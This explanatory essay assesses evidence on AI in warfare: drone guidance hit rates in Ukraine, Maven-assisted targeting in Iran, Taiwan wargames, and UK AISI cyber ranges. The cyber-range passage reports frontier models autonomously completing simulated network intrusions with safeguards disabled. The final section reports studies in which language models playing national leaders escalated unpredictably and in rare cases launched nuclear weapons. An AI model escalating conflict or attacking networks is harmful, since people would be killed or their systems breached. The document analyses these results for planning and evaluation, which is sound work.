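Each side can test its own software, but not against the software it will face. Suppose that, as a precaution, country A programs its drone force to keep 20 per cent more drones in the air than it detects on the other side. In tests against an opponent who flies a steady patrol of 10, the software launches 12 and stops. But if country B has adopted the same rule, its software responds to the 12 by increasing its own patrol to about 14, and A's then increases to about 17. Both programs passed their tests and are working as designed, but with one response every 30 seconds, one side has almost 400 drones in the air after 20 responses, or ten minutes.

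A programmer could prevent this by setting a maximum, but an enemy who discovered the maximum could exceed it. More testing would help only if each side could obtain the other's current software. If each side used ten versions of its program during a war, there would be a hundred possible pairings, and engineers on either side could test almost none of them in advance.

Paul Scharre suggests in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, that AI could change battle tactics so much that humans cannot keep up, a point he calls a "singularity" in warfare. The concern rests on reasoning about how AI systems behave, not on any recorded battle between them. People might step in if they have time, and commanders can choose to keep some decisions slow.

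A small difference between two planning systems might also matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues describe a planner's horizon as the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably work out the consequences. Some military moves are traps, attractive at first and harmful only several decisions later. Moving supply depots forward, for example, might speed up an advance for a week but leave the depots exposed in the third week. If the harm appears at the eighth decision, a planner that can see six decisions ahead will fall into the trap, while one that can see nine will avoid it and may set similar traps itself. Extending the first planner's horizon to seven decisions would not change the result, but extending it to eight would. People who expect performance to rise smoothly with computing power could fail to anticipate this sudden change.

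### Secrecy and the causes of war

During the Cold War, governments could count each other's missiles from satellites, but AI capabilities offer few such visible signs. Kreps, in a collection written with colleagues, points out that AI progress lies in datasets, private code and computer clusters, which outsiders struggle to assess. A country may therefore misjudge how a war would go, and that misjudgement can help cause the war.

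Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides could have kept. In his example, two countries dispute something worth $100, a war would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30

to each side. Any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so there is plenty of room for a deal.

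That room shrinks if both sides are optimistic. Let *p* be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *q* be B's estimate of its own. A will refuse anything below 100*p* − 20 dollars, and B anything below 100*q* − 20. Both can be satisfied only if these minimum demands add up to no more than $100, which means

*p* + *q* ≤ 1.4

If both put their chances of winning at 60 per cent, each demands at least $40 and they can still settle. If both put their chances at 75 per cent, each demands at least $55 and no division will satisfy both.

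Fearon did not think optimism was a sufficient explanation. Rational leaders would know that the other side might have information they lacked, and both could gain by sharing it. He argued that they fail to do so because they have incentives to mislead each other. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so its rivals discount what it claims. It may also hide its real strength, because an enemy who learned of it could prepare.

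His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this. Explaining how it planned to win would also have made the plan less likely to work.

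AI makes Japan's problem worse. Suppose the ministry has found a flaw in the software that guides an enemy's drones. Revealing the flaw might deter an attack, but the enemy's programmers could repair it within days, whereas displaying a tank division in a parade does not make it less effective. The ministry could publicly demonstrate its own defences, but foreign observers would not know whether it had chosen easy targets. Governments can make their claims more credible through costly steps such as mobilising troops, although Fearon notes that these can themselves create a real risk of war.

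Secrecy can also make governments cautious. In his 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon observes that an army that fears hackers have penetrated its systems will have less confidence in any complex operation. If both sides have this fear, it could make war slightly less likely. So hidden software makes each side's estimate less reliable, but the error could be towards either confidence or doubt. The danger is greatest when each side knows its own secret advantages and gives too little thought to the other's.

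Fearon's 1995 article describes another route to war, in which governments agree about their relative strength but cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives this route more weight for advanced AI. A country that expects its rival to become far stronger may doubt that the rival will then keep any promise it makes today, and may prefer to fight early.

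The secrecy that hampers governments also hampers outside forecasters. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, extended Fearon's reasoning to argue that the outbreak of war is partly random from an observer's point of view. If an analyst can see a difference in strength, the two governments can usually see it too and bargain over it. The wars that still happen are therefore caused largely by things nobody could see beforehand.

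### How moderate ranges become a very wide one

These uncertainties multiply. Suppose the ministry wants to know how many drones will hit their targets in one large raid:

hits = drones launched × share that withstand jamming × share that avoid decoys × share that get past the guns and interceptors

Each share applies to the drones that survived the previous step. The ministry's analysts give each factor a range whose high value is only twice the low one.

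| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 200 | 400 |
| Share that withstand jamming | 30% | 60% |
| Share that avoid decoys | 40% | 80% |
| Share that get past guns and interceptors | 25% | 50% |
| Drones that hit | 6 | 96 |

Because each of the four quantities is uncertain by a factor of two, the number of hits is uncertain by a factor of sixteen, from 6 to 96. An airfield might reopen the morning after 6 hits, but 96 could close it for the rest of the war. The numbers are invented, but each range comes from a problem described above. The number launched depends on how well the enemy's factories have adopted new designs, and resistance to jamming depends on how fast AI improves. The decoys' success depends on deception, and the last share depends on how the attackers' software reacts to the defenders'. The ministry can't narrow any of the four ranges because of secrecy.

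The extremes need not be likely. If each factor is independent and equally likely to take its low or its high value, there is a one in sixteen chance that all four are low, and the same chance that all four are high. In seven cases out of eight the raid causes between 12 and 48 hits, and the average is about 30. But the factors may move together. An enemy with excellent software could do well against jamming, decoys and interceptors, and the same engineers might speed up its factories. If all four factors were always high together or low together, the ministry would face either 6 hits or 96, with an average of 51. Because the analysts did not know how the factors were connected, they could get the average wrong even if they had every range right.

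### Could AI make war easier to predict?

Some people expect AI to make planning easier. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. Kreps argues more broadly, in her collection with colleagues, that the main danger lies in the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She argues that a well-designed AGI could simulate how a rival would read a blockade, or what sanctions would do to the economy of the country imposing them. Governments and companies would build their own simulators but use shared protocols. If rivals could at least agree on the likely consequences of a move, they would have fewer reasons to misread one another.

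Parts of this case are strong. Misreading has contributed to many crises, and a tool that alerted leaders to consequences they had overlooked would be useful even if it were often wrong. Pruet and colleagues report that in the past year AI has begun to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Better sensing also helps in many ordinary situations. Against an enemy with few decoys and no jammers, software that combines radar, sound and video may well make an imminent raid easier to predict.

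The claim is much weaker for the outcome of a future war. Fearon objects in the same collection that such forecasts have no real test data. Modellers can build a simulation, and AGI might improve it, but they would find it very hard to tell whether the improved forecasts were more accurate or seriously misleading. Success at forecasting world events does not remove this problem, because forecasters can check hundreds of questions about those events every year. A simulator also needs honest inputs, and governments have reason to hide or exaggerate the most important ones, their capabilities and intentions. Kreps assumes moderate transparency and admits that the first side to open up could be at a disadvantage if the other does not follow.

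In Geist's account, as Lin reports it, new military computers and networks have repeatedly fallen short of expectations, including the older promise of a transparent battlefield. The next generation won't necessarily fall short too, and average cases may become much clearer. But even real improvements might not make war less likely. Pruet and colleagues note that a better view of an opponent can encourage adventurism by making a government confident that it can win. If only one side had the better view, the war would become more predictable for that side but would still surprise the other.

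## Evidence from combat use and tests

Armed forces already use AI in war, so planners have some results to study. Most of the public detail comes from Ukraine and the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. Engineers have also tested autonomous drones and AI hacking systems under controlled conditions. But many of the published numbers measure how often people used the AI rather than what difference it made.

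### Guided drones in Ukraine

A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone into its target by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the radio link between pilot and drone within 200 to 300 metres. With *last-mile navigation*, the pilot locks on to the target from farther away, and a small computer on the drone then tracks the target in the video and steers the final approach without the radio link.

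In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar reports that this guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than a count of launches and hits, and drone makers benefit from a high number. The Kyiv Independent reports a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, based on preliminary results from one brigade. That claim comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes one of the guidance modules.

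The gain from guidance depends on how often the pilot would hit without it. Bondar estimates that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave the same range for manually controlled drones in general and described it as a decline. Guidance would multiply hits by seven or eight for crews that hit 10 per cent of the time, but by only about one and a half for pilots who already hit 50 per cent. Bondar's summary, "three to four times more likely to succeed", fits only crews that hit about 20 per cent of the time without guidance.

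She also reports that one or two drones now often do a job that used to take eight or nine. This follows from the same hit rates, so it is not separate evidence. On average, a hit takes about eight drones at a rate of 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

A strike counts as successful here if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably hit the tank, but perhaps not the part where a hit would destroy it. Sources also disagree about whether drones can hit moving targets. Drone manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9, a widely used system, can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h, whereas Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Both could be right if they describe different systems or different months.

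Breaking Defense (2025) extrapolated from the hit rates and predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if half of Ukraine's new drones had AI guidance. But if half of a fixed number of drones become four times as likely to hit, total hits rise by a factor of only 2.5. The rest of the predicted increase would have to come from more drones or deadlier hits.

Other Ukrainian figures measure activity. The defence ministry says the number of AI-guided strikes rose tenfold within a year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". In a robot assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered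 every machine by remote control, so counts of such missions mostly reflect radio links and human skill rather than AI.

### Target counts in Iran and Gaza

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes how planners used AI to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and put together strike packages.

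Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. Maven puts data from drones, satellites and other sensors on one map, and image-recognition models mark possible targets. An operator selects a target, compares the weapons available nearby and orders the strike. Defense One (2026) points out that the language model Claude, made by Anthropic, is one part of this system. When a news report credits "AI" with a strike, the term could therefore refer to any of several programs.

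The figure of 13,000 counts all strikes, including any that hit empty buildings. CSIS also reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. The average over the 38 days was about 340 a day, a third of the first day's figure, although planners had Maven throughout. The number of strikes must therefore also depend on other factors, such as how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets planners chose before the war.

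Officials have said much more about how heavily they used the software than about its results. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent from one month to the next. At one point, daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use produced in Iran. The head of US Central Command said that AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the systems.

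Faster targeting can multiply mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. If 5 per cent of chosen targets were wrong, a staff approving 30 targets a day would make an average of 1.5 mistakes a day, and one approving 340 would make 17. On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a school in Minab killed at least 175 people, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. An investigator would have to establish whether Maven proposed the target, and whether planners working without it would have noticed that the data were old, before counting those deaths as evidence about AI.

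Evidence from Gaza gives planners little they can use in calculations. CNAS lists Gaza with Ukraine and Venezuela among the places where AI has been part of real operations, which shows that the technology is in use but gives no accuracy rate. A planner would need to know how many of the people and buildings marked by a system were correctly identified, according to an independent check, and how accurate the same staff were without the system.

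### Separating AI from everything else

Militaries rarely introduce AI without changing other things at the same time, so comparing one year of a war with another measures the combined effect of all the changes. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. For 2026 it set aside around 30 billion euros for 9 million drones, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Drones could therefore have destroyed far more Russian vehicles in 2026 than in 2024 even if AI guidance had made no difference. Ukraine is also changing its tactics, doctrine and technology almost in real time, as Bondar observed at an event published as CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026).

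Hit rates have the same problem on a smaller scale. Installing a guidance module can mean replacing the drone's analogue camera with a digital one, so some of the improvement may come from a better picture. Commanders may also give new equipment to their best crews. Suppose novices hit 10 per cent of the time by hand and skilled pilots 40 per cent. If novices fly four out of five ordinary drones, ordinary drones hit 16 per cent of the time overall. Skilled crews receive the first guided drones and hit 75 per cent. Comparing the two totals would credit guidance with a gain of 59 percentage points, but the crews who used it gained only 35. Novices might gain more than skilled crews, since guidance replaces the skill they lack.

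Sometimes a condition outside the drone determines whether a mission succeeds. In November 2026, new restrictions on the satellite service Starshield disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska writes that after three days all missions using the service had reportedly failed. A success rate measured the week before would have depended on satellite access as well as on the interceptors.

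A randomised trial could isolate the effect of guidance. Crews would fly identical drones and cameras, and toss a coin before each launch to decide whether to use the lock-on. Analysts would count every drone launched, including those lost on the way, and someone who did not know which drones had used guidance would judge the hits. A trial with 100 launches of each kind would be small compared with a purchase of a million drones, and it would measure the gain to within about 12 percentage points if the true hit rates were near 20 per cent without guidance and 70 per cent with it.

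Commanders under attack may reasonably refuse to switch off a system that works. Brigades could instead receive the modules in random order, so that analysts could compare equipped brigades with those still waiting. Neither design would show what happens once guided drones are common. Russian units would have far more reason to prepare for guided drones if they made up half of all drones than when they were one in 200.

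To test Maven, two staffs could plan from the same intelligence, one with the software and one without, while referees score their speed and mistakes. The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises came closer to this than the strike counts from Iran. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. This is much better evidence than a count of targets because it compares the number of people needed for the same performance. But the older cell had older sensors and communications and was fighting a war, while the newer one was in an exercise.

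### Trials of autonomous systems

Trials can hold constant the conditions that vary in combat. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, ran what they called large-scale trials of guided FPV drones. Defense Daily reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. Engineers can use such trials to compare guidance systems, but the results would not apply to different targets, such as a truck hidden under trees.

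In 2024 the American company Shield AI demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine. According to CSIS, the aircraft first flew successfully on a test range against seven powerful jammers operating at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 km into contested territory, where it found a battery of Russian-made Buk air-defence missiles and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. The company's engineers supported the mission in the field, so this demanding test shows that the aircraft can do the job but not how often an ordinary crew would succeed. The same limit applies to a Ukrainian brigade's combat test of an AI-navigated ground robot, which Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) presents as a world first.

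Even a published rate can be hard to use if it is unclear what it is a percentage of. The Decoder, drawing on the CSIS report, gives a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network that detects drones by their sound. If that is the share of alarms that are false, a crew that receives 100 alarms will be misled once or twice. If it is the share of harmless sounds that trigger an alarm, a network that hears 10,000 lorries and motorcycles in a night will produce 160 false alarms. An air-defence planner would need many more crews in the second case.

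### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published some of the most detailed results on AI in cyber operations. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for an AI model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and then extract protected data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model that fails to finish still receives a score.

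In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better a few weeks later and also solved Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones twice in ten attempts when AISI first tested it. AISI later reported three in ten.

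AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

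| Range | Model | Runs in which it finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

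These are measured outcomes, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By the usual 95 per cent standard, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and six in ten with a true rate between 26 and 88 per cent. The increase from three to six could therefore be partly luck. Twelve successes in twelve are stronger evidence and imply a true rate above roughly 74 per cent, though only at that test range.

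The Last Ones leaves out much of what an attacker would face in a war. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it is not penalised for setting off alarms. These omissions matter a great deal in a long attack. If all 32 steps had to succeed and each had the same independent chance, a 60 per cent success rate would imply about 98.4 per cent at each step. Defenders who reduced the rate at each step to 93 per cent would cut the success rate of the whole attack to about 10 per cent. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the fall might be smaller, but a modest defence could still change the result.

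Zero Energy had automated protection on individual machines but still had no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, a configuration error made internal services easier to reach than AISI had intended, and the network was small and had no cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

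Other limits could make the results too low. AISI caps how much computing a model may use on The Last Ones and expects performance to keep improving beyond the cap. It called the Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. A planner who knows only that the test was artificial therefore cannot tell whether to adjust its results up or down.

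Running the same attack with and without a defender helps show how much the attacker's success depended on the lack of opposition. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) makes this comparison, using the same AI model as attacker and defender. In one set of tests, the attacker took over both networks when there was no defender. The drop in its success when the defender is active measures the effect of opposition, at least from that defender.

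### Carrying a result to another war

Skydio, an American drone maker, designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where enemies did little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut its communications and range, and Ukrainian troops lost trust in it. Even accurate reports of good results in the earlier wars would not have predicted this, because one condition, the amount of jamming, had changed.

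Planners can guard against such surprises by listing the conditions behind a result, marking those that will differ in the war they are planning for, and widening the estimate for each difference. The list should include the target, the weather, the crews, the enemy's defences, what counted as success, who reported it, and any deliberate interference. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) names several kinds of interference, including corrupting a model's training data, blinding its sensors and cutting its data links. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises American forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations.

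Suppose the ministry choosing air defences is considering cheap interceptor drones that use last-mile navigation to ram attacking drones. A salesman quotes the Ukrainian hit rate of 70 to 80 per cent. At that rate, stopping a raid of 200 drones would take about 250 to 290 interceptors on average.

The ministry's planners first widen the range of the quoted rate. Because the rate comes from interviews, they lower the bottom to 50 per cent, the best rate Bondar gives for skilled pilots without guidance. They raise the top to 95 per cent because software will improve over ten years. They then judge how much each changed condition could reduce the rate, and express each reduction as a range of multipliers.

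| Condition | In Ukraine | In the ministry's war | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming near the target | Drone steers itself after lock-on | Much the same | 1 |
| Target | Tank, trench or vehicle | Small drone flying at 180 km/h | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Finding the target | Pilot sees it on video | Often at night, with help from radar | 0.6 to 1 |
| Enemy's response | Guided drones still rare | Ten years to add decoys and evasive manoeuvres | 0.5 to 0.9 |

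The lowest result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6 per cent. The highest is 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or about 77 per cent. Stopping the same raid would now take from 260 to 3,300 interceptors on average. These factors are invented, and real ones would also be judgements, so planners should write them down before they see how the result affects the case for the purchase they prefer.

The table also shows that a test would help most by replacing the salesman's figure and the factors for target and visibility with a measurement. The ministry could fire 100 interceptors at fast target drones at night. If 40 hit, the true rate would probably lie between 30 and 50 per cent. After allowing for the enemy's response, the planners would expect a rate of 15 to 45 per cent with the software they had tested, so they would need about 440 to 1,330 interceptors for the raid. More firings would narrow the range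 of the measured rate, but they would not show how an enemy would redesign his drones after seeing the interceptors.

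## Evidence from wargames and simulations

The ministry's officers can act out a war that has not happened by playing a wargame, in which people make the decisions of the opposing sides and rules or referees determine the consequences. One team might send 200 drones in three waves, while the other decides how many interceptors to hold back during the first wave. A computer simulation can run the same raid thousands of times without players, but its forces may do things that no commander would. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) gives the example of simulated aircraft that run out of long-range missiles and, instead of being sent elsewhere, keep flying at better-armed ships until every aircraft is destroyed.

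*The First Battle of the Next War*, published by CSIS, reports the results of 24 runs of a wargame designed for the study, in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. It is one of the best-documented series of wargames available to the public.

### What goes into the rules

In the CSIS game, a player rolls a 20-sided die for every 25 supersonic missiles fired at a group of ships. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one, 14 to 17 means two, and 18 or 19 means three. A 20 destroys the whole group. In the designers' demonstration, 24 Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles at three American ships, and the four rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2. Each ship takes one hit, and none can keep fighting.

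The die rolls are based on estimates of how well each part of the defence performs. Cancian and his co-authors assumed, for instance, that ships would fire two interceptors at each incoming missile and that each interceptor had a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Both would then miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the time. If AI raised each interceptor's chance to 85 per cent, both would miss about 2 per cent of the time, so a quarter as many missiles would get past them. A designer can therefore represent better software by changing one number and playing the game again.

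Choosing the number is harder. Cancian and colleagues note that tests before the Vietnam War suggested the American AIM-7 air-to-air missile would hit 71 per cent of the time, but its kill rate in combat was 9 per cent. Designers can correct for such gaps where similar battles have been fought, and Cancian and colleagues based China's ability to land troops partly on the landings at Normandy and Okinawa. The ministry has no such history for raids by hundreds of AI-guided drones, so it would have to base its rules on tests, which could be as misleading as the AIM-7's.

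### Invasion and blockade of Taiwan

The CSIS team built a base scenario from the assumptions it thought most likely, then changed some of them. Pessimistic scenarios favoured China and optimistic ones favoured Taiwan and its partners. In another scenario, Taiwan fought alone.

| Scenario | Games | Chinese troops ashore at the end | Share of Taiwan held by China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 30,000 | 7% | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China |
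| Pessimistic | 18 or 19 | 43,000 | 17% | Three clear Chinese defeats, otherwise stalemate |
| Optimistic | 2 | 22,000 | 2% | Two clear Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan alone | 1 | 165,000 | All | Chinese victory |

The figures for troops and territory are averages, and the report gives two different counts of the pessimistic games. Most games covered three or four weeks of fighting, and many of the stalemates would have continued for months afterwards. Even the successful defences involved heavy losses. The United States lost between 90 and 774 aircraft in each game.

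To find out what it would take for China to win against American intervention, the team built an extreme scenario called "Ragnarok". China won this scenario, in which American fighters could not use bases in Japan because Japan stayed neutral, and American bombers could not carry out their missions either.

The team also judged how much each assumption mattered. One of the most important was whether the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile, could hit moving ships. The United States would have thousands of them, but only about 450 of a specialised anti-ship missile, which American players used up within a week in every base game. The designers had not planned to study the JASSM-ER, but after several games they noticed that the result depended on it. They found no clear answer in the public literature, so they added it to the assumptions they varied. Turning a vague worry about the outcome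 into a factual question that someone can test is perhaps the most useful thing a wargame can do for a planner.

Assuming better American fighters and better-trained pilots made little difference, because there was little air-to-air combat and most of the American planes lost were destroyed on the ground by Chinese missiles. Spreading the planes over more airfields saved far more of them. Weaker ship defences on both sides helped Taiwan, because China had many more ships exposed to attack.

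These rankings are informed judgements. Most of the pessimistic games changed at least four assumptions at once, and the players also changed their strategies from game to game, so nobody could isolate the effect of a single assumption as in an experiment. Cancian and colleagues say they do not claim to have done so.

The scorecard lists 25 assumptions that the team varied, and none of them concerns AI. The rules do include cyberattacks, with what the team calls significant but not magical effects. For example, the United States could cut power to some Chinese ports and reduce the number of troops they sent by 20 per cent for one turn. To explore what AI might change, a planner could start with the inputs that proved decisive, such as the hit rates of anti-ship missiles and how fast Taiwan's army reacts, and ask how far AI could shift each.

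In 2025, CSIS published a second series of wargames, on a blockade of Taiwan, with 26 games reported in Cancian and Heginbotham's *Lights Out?*. According to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025), China's options ranged from coastguard crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on American and Japanese forces, and Taiwan could submit or try to break the blockade. The designers modeled which merchant ships would be available and how much of their cargo would arrive. In five of the games, players faced no limit on how far they could escalate (copy of the study at The Republic of Agora, 2025).

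In the blockade games, players on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway, a result that a model of ships and cargo could not have produced. At higher levels of escalation, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China often lost more. A minister who regards a blockade as the safe alternative to an invasion has good reason to reconsider, although five groups of players cannot show how often real leaders would escalate.

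### Why the share of games won is not a probability

The share of games that China lost depends on how many of each kind the team chose to play. Taking the lower count, China was clearly defeated in 5 of the 21 base and pessimistic games, or 24 per cent. The team played so many pessimistic games because the base games had gone well for Taiwan and it wanted to see how much bad luck the defence could survive. If it had played 18 base games and 3 pessimistic ones, and each kind had gone the same way as often as before, about 60 per cent would have ended in a clear Chinese defeat, with nothing changed about Taiwan, China or the United States.

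To turn game results into a probability, a planner would need two sets of numbers:

P(defence succeeds) = sum, over every set of assumptions, of P(those assumptions hold) × P(success if they hold)

Games give some information about the last term but none about the one before it. There are also too many combinations of assumptions to play. If each of 25 assumptions can be true or false, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations, and 24 games can cover fewer than one in a million of them.

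Even under a single set of assumptions, the games give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. With two clear victories in three base games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 9 to 99 per cent. Results also depend on who is playing. In one game, a player on the Chinese side tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. Cancian and colleagues note that anyone who had seen only that game would have drawn a badly wrong conclusion. More games would reduce this kind of error, but would not correct an error in the rules. If real interceptors hit 40 per cent of the time, instead of the 70 per cent assumed in the standard rule, every game played with that rule was wrong in the same direction.

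The study's main conclusion is that an invasion in 2026 would probably fail if Taiwan resisted, the United States joined the fighting within days, American forces could use their bases in Japan, and they had enough long-range anti-ship missiles. Reporting a wargame's result conditionally is reasonable, but leaving out the conditions changes the claim a great deal. If each of the four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of all four being met would be only 41 per cent.

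The Pentagon's classified games reportedly go much worse for the United States, and Cancian and his co-authors offer several explanations. Some games cover only the first days, before American reinforcements arrive. Others push a plan until it fails or are meant to make officers less complacent. In many, referees decide the results by judgement. Repeated defeats in games designed to find weaknesses are no better a forecast than repeated victories in fair ones.

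### Games about AI itself

Some games also focus on autonomous systems or AI. Cancian and colleagues describe a series by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who gave players the same crisis but varied whether the aircraft shot down was a drone or crewed. Because he changed only that detail and recorded the players' discussions, he could examine whether losing a drone puts less pressure on leaders to escalate. For a ministry that expects to lose drones every week, this is more useful than a large campaign game that includes drones without isolating their effect.

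RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises put players in the roles of senior American officials who must respond to a crisis involving advanced AI. In the Robot Insurgency scenario (2025), cyberattacks cause deaths in the United States, and the officials do not know whether the attacker is a foreign state, a criminal group or AI agents that nobody controls. RAND reported that the players' choices depended heavily on attribution. Retaliation makes sense if a state is responsible, but if the attacker is runaway software, it would be useless and could start a war with an innocent country.

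The exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, because its designers wrote the attack into the scenario. It does suggest that a government could prepare a way to establish quickly whether an attack came from a person or a machine, and a plan for the hours before anyone knows.

### Language models as players

Expert players are expensive and can rarely spare more than a day, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models.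 The models and experts made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what it did. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their escalation rates are now only of historical interest. Comparing models with people is still the right test, but later studies have often left it out.

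The experiment in *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) was less realistic than a full game but more controlled. Chupilkin wrote five short scenarios in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini leads a nuclear-armed power and must decide whether to go to war. Each scenario listed seven facts, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths, and each fact had a high and a low version. That gives 2⁷, or 128, versions of each scenario and 640 in all. He ran every version 100 times, asking the model for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

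The average score was 35. These are the average effects of switching each fact from its low to its high version:

| Fact | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Strong domestic support | +26 |
| High chance of victory | +23 |
| Window of opportunity closing | +1 |
| Heavy civilian casualties | −6 |
| Severe economic shock | −7 |
| Heavy military casualties | −8 |
| Universal international condemnation | −9 |

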